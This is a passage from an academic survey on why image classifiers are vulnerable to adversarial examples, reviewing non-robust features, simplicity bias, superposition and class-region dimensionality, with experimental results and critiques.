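Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn to classify images from non-robust features alone. They perturbed each training image, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every aeroplane became a "car" and every cat a "deer". They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

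| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks learned to recognise aeroplanes without seeing a correctly labelled one, so the perturbations must contain information that generalises to new photographs.

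The version with random classes is weaker evidence, because the perturbation can also shift a robust feature slightly towards the new label. For example, suppose two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions have noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate and centres 4 from the origin in opposite directions. If 50,000 examples get random labels and each moves 0.5 towards the centre for its new label, a linear classifier that averages the inputs, each multiplied by its new label (+1 or −1), gets about 99.98% of new, unaltered inputs right. The feature it learns is robust, since a typical input is 4 from the boundary. If every example instead gets the wrong label and moves 0.5 towards that label's centre, the same method misclassifies nearly every new input.

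In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. A classifier trained only on those features reached 23.5% accuracy with the random-label set and 6.8%, which is below chance, with the next-class set. More complex robust features could leak more. Robust features may therefore explain much of the 63.3%, but Goh found no sign that they explain the 43.7%. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the next-class set partly to exclude such leakage.

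In the next-class version, a network that relied on what people see would give test images the next class, labelling aeroplanes as cars, for example. The trained network did so on only 16.2% of test images. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, a new network trained on the resulting images gave the next class on 65.5% of test images and the correct class on 5.8%.

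The experiment also distinguishes non-robust features from the mixtures that the definition allows. In the two-point example, moving $(1,0)$ by 0.2 against the fragile classifier's weights gives about $(0.98,-0.20)$, labelled −1, and the opposite move takes $(-1,0)$ to about $(-0.98,0.20)$, labelled +1. A classifier trained on these two new points, starting from zero weights, gets both original points wrong because the perturbation changed mainly the useless coordinate. Likewise, a new network would learn nothing from perturbations along weights left over from a random start about photographs that have no component in those directions.

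Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it reached 63% accuracy, relabelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 images it had misclassified. A new network trained on this set reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace also used a digit classifier to label photographs of clothing, and a new network trained only on those photographs recognised 91% of handwritten digits. Wallace attributes these results to distillation, in which the labels pass on what the first network learned.

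Engstrom and colleagues replied that they do propose that features pass from the first network to the new one, and that the new network could not have become accurate if those features were useless. The reply is convincing but incomplete, because ordinary training had already selected those features in the first network.

The theory of implicit bias helps explain how perturbations can contain class information. At a KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network, the gradient that an attacker follows is, like the weights, a weighted sum of training inputs, with the sign of each input set by its label. In 2024, Soichiro Kumano and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer trained on mutually orthogonal examples, perturbations that look like noise can contain enough class information for a new network to classify well.

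### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature. The usual attack lowers one network's loss for the wrong class. Nakkiran's attack also keeps the average loss of ten other networks low for the right class, so it searches for changes that fool only the first network. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the usual attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on the original network and 52.1% of the time on a newly trained one. Nakkiran's attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the original network and 0.8% of the time on the new one.

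Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the label. Networks trained on the usual perturbations got 23.7% of ordinary test images right and gave the next class for 40.4%. Those trained on the new perturbations got only 2.5% right and gave the next class for 75.9%. Ilyas and colleagues had found that networks trained on the usual perturbations gave the right class more often than the next one, so which pattern a network learns seems to depend on the details of the attack.

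Nakkiran also built a task whose data has no fragile direction. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, as in the law of robustness. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so stopping earlier would have avoided the problem.

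Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They claim that a network will remain vulnerable while it uses non-robust features, even if its bugs are corrected. They said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from features, or that the dataset is the only cause.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. For each successful attack, they measured how much the average output of four separately trained networks changed between the original and the altered image. They divided that change by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means that the other networks respond to the perturbation much as they would to a real change of class, and a value near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64% of successful attacks had values below 0.1 at a budget of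 1/255, but only 0.2% did at the usual budget of 8/255. Bugs are therefore common among the smallest perturbations, but the usual attack rarely depends on them at the usual budget.

A change in training can also reduce the bugs without changing the features. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of successful attacks with values below 0.1 from 64% to 28%. But the average $\ell_2$ change needed to manipulate the features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

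The four other networks had the same architecture and training procedure as the attacked one, so under this measure a fault that the procedure produces every time would wrongly count as a feature of the data.

### What transfer shows

If two networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that changes those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the next-class images, which were made with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. Five architectures are few, but Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same pattern, since they don't transfer to other networks and a new network learns nothing useful from them.

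Li and colleagues tested whether architecture or training method matters more for the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. They compared ordinary training with labels to three self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabeled images by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. The images alone therefore don't determine which perturbations work.

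Li and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images made to match either a robust network or an ordinary supervised one. In the worst case across the four training methods, networks trained on the robust images kept 79% of the accuracy they reached with normal photographs, compared with 31% for the non-robust images. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than real features.

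That conclusion seems too strong. The patterns do predict the labels of new photographs, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues mean by "useful". A faint pattern that separates cats from dogs may not help a network fill in a missing patch, so a network trained on that task would be unlikely to learn it. The results do show that the training objective helps determine which of the available patterns a network uses.

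### Which features does training select?

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, found that gradient descent on very wide networks tends to learn robust features first. In the lazy regime, such a network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs. The comparisons between the training inputs form a matrix $\Theta$ with eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the trained network's prediction is a sum of one feature per eigenvector:

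$$f(x)=\sum_i \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\Theta(x,X)^{\top}v_i\,v_i^{\top}Y.$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, and $\Theta(x,X)$ contains a comparison of $x$ with each training input. With the squared loss, the unlearned part of feature $i$ shrinks like $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, so a feature whose eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to learn.

On handwritten digits and on photographs of cars and aeroplanes, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and many later ones were useful but fragile. Robustness therefore falls as training continues and accuracy improves. The leading features looked much the same across seven architectures, which could help explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. But when Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the robust features, they couldn't get reasonable accuracy without losing robustness.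 They tested the separate features with only a one-step attack, which may overstate how robust those features are.

A trained network can also fail to use features that would have made it more robust. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data with 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. A single threshold separates the classes on one coordinate, but on each of the other 49 the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs several thresholds. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some coordinates among the examples and measured how its answers changed.

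Shuffling all 49 complex coordinates had no effect, while shuffling the simple one reduced the network's accuracy to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. With the simple coordinate present, they relied on it instead, even when noise limited it to 95% accuracy and each complex coordinate still allowed 100%.

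This preference makes a network fragile because an adversary has to change only one feature. Suppose changing any one coordinate by 0.1 makes it indicate the wrong class. A classifier that uses one coordinate fails at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.1. A majority vote over 49 coordinates fails only when 25 of them change, which takes a distance of $0.1\times\sqrt{25}=0.5$. Shah and colleagues proved that gradient descent produces this preference in a two-layer ReLU network on a simplified version of the data, even when the classes are much closer together in the simple coordinate than in the complex one.

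They also joined images of the digits 0 and 1 to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to identify the class. Four deep architectures used only the digits, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. A single perturbation that fooled one of these networks on many images had 99.3% of its budget in the digit half. On the synthetic data, three different types of network were vulnerable to perturbations in nearly the same direction. A bias that many architectures share can therefore also cause adversarial examples to transfer between them, even when the data contain other features.

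Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same simplicity bias explains fragility on natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the early evidence came from partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. The bias also does not fit easily with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a classifier uses any feature that predicts the label, because the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments ignored dozens of features that predicted it perfectly. The kernel results suggest that a simple feature need not be fragile.

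Still, training can select a fragile feature that the data supplies, and the relabelling experiment doesn't show that accurate classification needs that feature. In the earlier example, a linear classifier averages 100 orthogonal clusters with centres of length 100. If each centre is moved 15 in the direction that fools this classifier and given the opposite label, a new averaging classifier trained on the altered points gets all the original centres right. The perturbation therefore contains a useful feature of the data, but a network that responds to each cluster separately would be just as accurate and would withstand changes of up to 50.

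Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case. A perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists, but training with any standard loss produces an accurate, fragile one that also uses a second, non-robust feature. Ordinary training would produce a robust classifier if that feature were removed from the data, and so would training on perturbed examples with the feature left in.

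## Does the way a trained network represents its inputs make it vulnerable?

Some researchers examine the learned function, rather than the data or training, for a property that lets many tiny changes to an input add up to a different answer. Such a property might only be another way of saying that the decision boundary is close to the input. The best test is to change only that property and see whether robustness changes too.

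### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial vulnerability to linearity. In a linear classifier, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which can be large when there are many inputs. Suppose a colour photograph has 150,528 values and every weight has size 0.1. Changing each value by 0.007 in this way lowers the score by 105, although each change contributes only 0.0007. Changes of the same size with random signs typically move the score by only 0.27.

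Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable, because designers choose units such as ReLU whose nearly linear behavior makes them easy to train. On this view, the vulnerability comes mainly from the architecture. They added that a deep network can represent a robust function, but that the ordinary training objective doesn't require one.

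The main objection is still Tanay and Griffin's point that the clean score also grows with the number of inputs. If each value in the photograph adds 0.005 to the clean score on average, the total is 753, and reversing it takes a change of 0.05 per value. An image with 784 values would also need a change of 0.05 per value.

Linear classifiers can be fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and changing every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. But Tanay and Griffin point out that these changes are easy to see and look roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, while the changes that fool deep networks on photographs are imperceptible and look like noise. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that linearity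 does not easily explain why attacks with many steps work better than a single step along the gradient.

### Features that share dimensions

Superposition is a more specific explanation of which small changes add up. Here, a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations (the outputs of its units). A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 perpendicular directions. If it represents 100 features, which is an example of superposition, some of their directions overlap, so changing one feature also changes how strongly the layer represents others.

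Three features in a plane can point 120° apart. If their strengths are $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, projecting the activations onto the first direction gives

$$a_1-\tfrac12a_2-\tfrac12a_3.$$

Raising the second feature by 0.4 lowers this reading of the first by 0.2, although the first feature hasn't changed. Ordinary inputs cause little interference as long as few features are active at once, but an adversary can activate many.

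In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The features were sparse, meaning each was zero on most inputs. With sparse features, a network gains more from representing extra features than it loses through interference, so sparser data lead to more superposition.

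Without superposition, the combined weights that reconstruct the first feature are $(1,0,0,\dots)$. With superposition, they are something like $(1,c,-c,c,\dots)$ for some small $c$, and an adversary can use all the small entries together. When 100 features of length 1 share 20 dimensions, the root-mean-square length of these weight vectors is at least $\sqrt5$ for any arrangement of the directions. A well-chosen input change of a given size can therefore typically move a feature's reconstructed value at least 2.2 times as far as it could without superposition.

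Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input length. As they made the features sparser and superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 30 networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, but they argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLU units active for an attack to work through.

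They also ran the intervention in reverse, making the networks robust with adversarial training and then measuring superposition. At a given sparsity, the number of features per dimension fell. In the networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice the average interference of the robust one. This reverse experiment is weaker evidence that superposition causes vulnerability, because adversarial training could reduce superposition and vulnerability separately. Many of the robust networks were also more robust than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

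In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that adversarially trained toy networks have less superposition because they represent fewer features. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features were 30 times as strong as the other 70, which stood for non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest sparsities. This outcome depends partly on the strengths, because the error from losing a feature grows with the square of its strength. Dropping a weak feature therefore adds only 1/900 as much error as dropping a strong one.

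### Interference in a classifier

Elhage and colleagues' toy networks reconstruct their inputs, but a classifier only has to get the largest score right. Stevinson and colleagues therefore built a task in which each input contains some evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear layer compresses the evidence into $m$ dimensions, and a second layer turns it into scores. The researchers could recompute the correct label after any change to the input, so they counted an attack as successful only if it left the correct label unchanged.

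Suppose a layer represents four classes as the directions north, east, south and west in two dimensions, and an input has evidence of 1 for north, 0.8 for east, and 0.1 each for south and west. The layer stores only north minus south and east minus west, so north scores 0.9 and east scores 0.7. An adversary lowers the evidence for north and west, and raises it for east and south, by 0.05 each. Both scores are now 0.8, and a slightly larger change makes the network classify the input as east, although north still has more evidence, 0.95 against 0.85. The adversary's change has length 0.1. If each class had its own dimension, changing the classification would take a change of length 0.14, and the correct label would change too.

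Overlap doesn't always cause errors. When three classes are represented by directions 120° apart, each class's score is 1.5 times its own evidence minus half the total evidence for all three. The subtracted amount is the same for every class, so the class with the most evidence always gets the highest score. Interference causes errors here only when it affects some classes more than others.

Stevinson and colleagues varied both the number of classes and the number of dimensions. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

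| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can't explain the difference, although more classes could make the task harder even without superposition. Eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%, while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%. When the layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without changing the correct label. These results are good evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability in the toy task.

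The theory also predicts the form of the attack. Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input, and let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the directions that the network uses to score the correct class and the wrong one. The most damaging $\ell_2$ change is proportional to

$$W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

The perturbations that projected gradient descent found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about zero for random directions. The match confirms the calculation, but the formula would also hold without any overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the formula doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

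Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions inside a layer leaves the best perturbation unchanged, so an attack should transfer between two networks whose features have the same angles between them. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which classes tended to be active together. When classes were active independently, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to be active together, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. In this task, the data therefore determine how networks pack their features, and so whether attacks transfer.

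### Superposition in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow linear layer before the final scores of a vision transformer and trained the whole network from scratch to distinguish the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They attacked it with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. The last column of the table uses a correlation to measure how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effect on the scores of the classes it wasn't aimed at.

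| Dimensions | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The correlations follow the prediction, and two other architectures gave the same pattern. But part of the pattern is unavoidable, because with two dimensions all ten scores depend on just two numbers. An attack that raises one class's score and lowers another's therefore also determines much of how the other eight change.

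Robust accuracy hardly changed, although the experiment removed most of the overlap between class directions. Of the images that the network classified correctly, it still classified about 20% correctly after the attack with two dimensions and 15% with ten. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images did fall along with clean accuracy, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability isn't a side effect of low capacity. But the result also implies that superposition in the last layer isn't the main reason these networks are fragile. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary, and suggest that an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. Superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't vary, could still be important.

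They also found signs of superposition without a narrow layer. When they raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of directions containing 95% of the variance in the network's internal representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities. That would be surprising, because Tanay and Griffin, and Melamed and colleagues, found that regularisation made simpler classifiers more robust. However, the correlation describes which classes an attack affects, and it can rise even if the robust radius does not fall.

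Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They could not change its superposition directly, so they compared an ordinary version with versions adversarially trained at three perturbation budgets. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The autoencoders had smaller errors on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition.

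The smaller error has another plausible explanation, although they could think of none. A robust network may use fewer features or simpler combinations of them, which would make its activations easier to approximate even if the directions didn't overlap. The survey also warns that nobody has tested the confounds of this measure. In the same networks, attacks with many steps increased the number of active dictionary directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack increased it only to 128. We would expect this if strong attacks work by activating many interfering features, but the evidence is correlational.

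### How large is the region for each class?

Salvatore and colleagues describe the learned function at a larger scale. For each class, they consider the region containing every image that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9, and ask how many dimensions the region fills.

To sample the region, they start from an image of random noise with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that most increases the log probability of the class, moving any value that leaves the allowed range back to its edge, until the probability passes 0.9. From up to a million such samples, they calculate the participation ratio,

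$$\frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\dots},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the samples along their $i$-th principal direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images in a class. A different estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. The network confidently labels the samples as cats or trucks, even though they look like noise to people.

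Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a region fills so much of image space that every image lies close to it. They model the region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a space of $D$ dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point is then about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Each dimension that the ellipsoid doesn't occupy adds 1/6, because that is the variance of the difference between two random pixel values.

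In their example with $D=3{,}072$, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that uses every dimension. The model reproduces the trend but not the size of the effect, because a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows an $\ell_2$ change of at most 1.7.

The same excess appears in very different networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet had a ratio above 130,000, out of a maximum of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions instead of fixed class labels. They sampled images whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6, while natural images typically reach only about 0.3 with a short caption. The ratio was above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and similar captions.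 A caption of random letters gave the same result, so the size of the region depends little on the caption's meaning.

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. More robust networks had class regions with a lower average dimension, and those regions were farther from random noise. Even the most robust networks had an average ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times the ratio for natural images. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for deer, dogs and horses were between 80 and 140, and some samples from those regions were recognisable as the right animal. ImageNet networks showed a similar trend.

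### Is a large class region a cause?

The measured dimension depends on the fragility it is supposed to explain. If a network is fragile on noise, the sampler only has to change each noise image slightly, so the samples are still almost pure noise. A million unaltered noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 131,000 at ImageNet size, close to the values for the ordinary networks. A ratio near the maximum may therefore show little more than that noise images lie near the region. In a robust network, the sampler has to change the noise much more, which can replace the random variation with patterns the samples share.

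Strictly speaking, the region has the full 3,072 dimensions in all of these networks. The probability changes continuously with the pixels, so any image above the 0.9 threshold can be changed slightly in any direction and stay above it. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, but in the ellipsoid model, $d$ is the region's exact dimension.

A large class region also doesn't have to be close to real images. In Tanay and Griffin's problem, half of each image is noise and the other half is plain. A linear classifier that averages the plain half assigns about half of image space to each class, and noise images lie almost on its boundary. The sampling method would report nearly the maximum dimension. Yet to change the classifier's answer on an image from the dataset, every pixel in the plain half has to change by about 0.5. A robust classifier can therefore have class regions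 with far more dimensions than the data, contrary to Salvatore and colleagues' suggestion that robustness is impossible without closing that gap.

For natural images the link may be closer. When Salvatore and colleagues started the sampler from photographs instead of noise, the distances to the truck region ranked the networks in much the same way. But nearly all the robust networks in the comparison had been adversarially trained, which could shrink the regions and increase the robust radius through separate mechanisms. One of them withstood attack on 43% of test images although the ratio for its frog region was 3,016, almost as high as in an ordinary network. None of these experiments changed the dimension directly. One could do so by training a network to give low confidence on noise, without perturbing its natural training images, and could then test whether its robust accuracy on photographs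 improved.

### Where these properties come from

The clean objective allows large class regions because it doesn't constrain the network's output on images far from the training data. A network can label a noise image "truck" with complete confidence without increasing its training loss. Adversarial training doesn't use pure noise either, only slightly altered photographs, so it probably affects the regions by making the function change more slowly in general.

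Superposition has a clearer origin, at least in toy models. It appears when the data contain many sparse features, the layer is too narrow to separate them, and the loss measures average rather than worst-case error. Elhage and colleagues note that the best solution can use superposition even with unlimited data. In that case, neither more data nor a better optimiser would remove the vulnerability, but a wider layer or a different objective could.

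Features can also interfere when a layer is wide enough to represent each one separately. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of feature purification, gradient descent itself adds the small unwanted weights that an adversary exploits, so the vulnerability comes from the training process. Measuring the interference in a trained network wouldn't show whether a narrow layer or gradient descent had produced it. Widening the layer and retraining could help tell the two apart, because extra width removes the need for features to overlap but doesn't stop gradient descent from mixing them.
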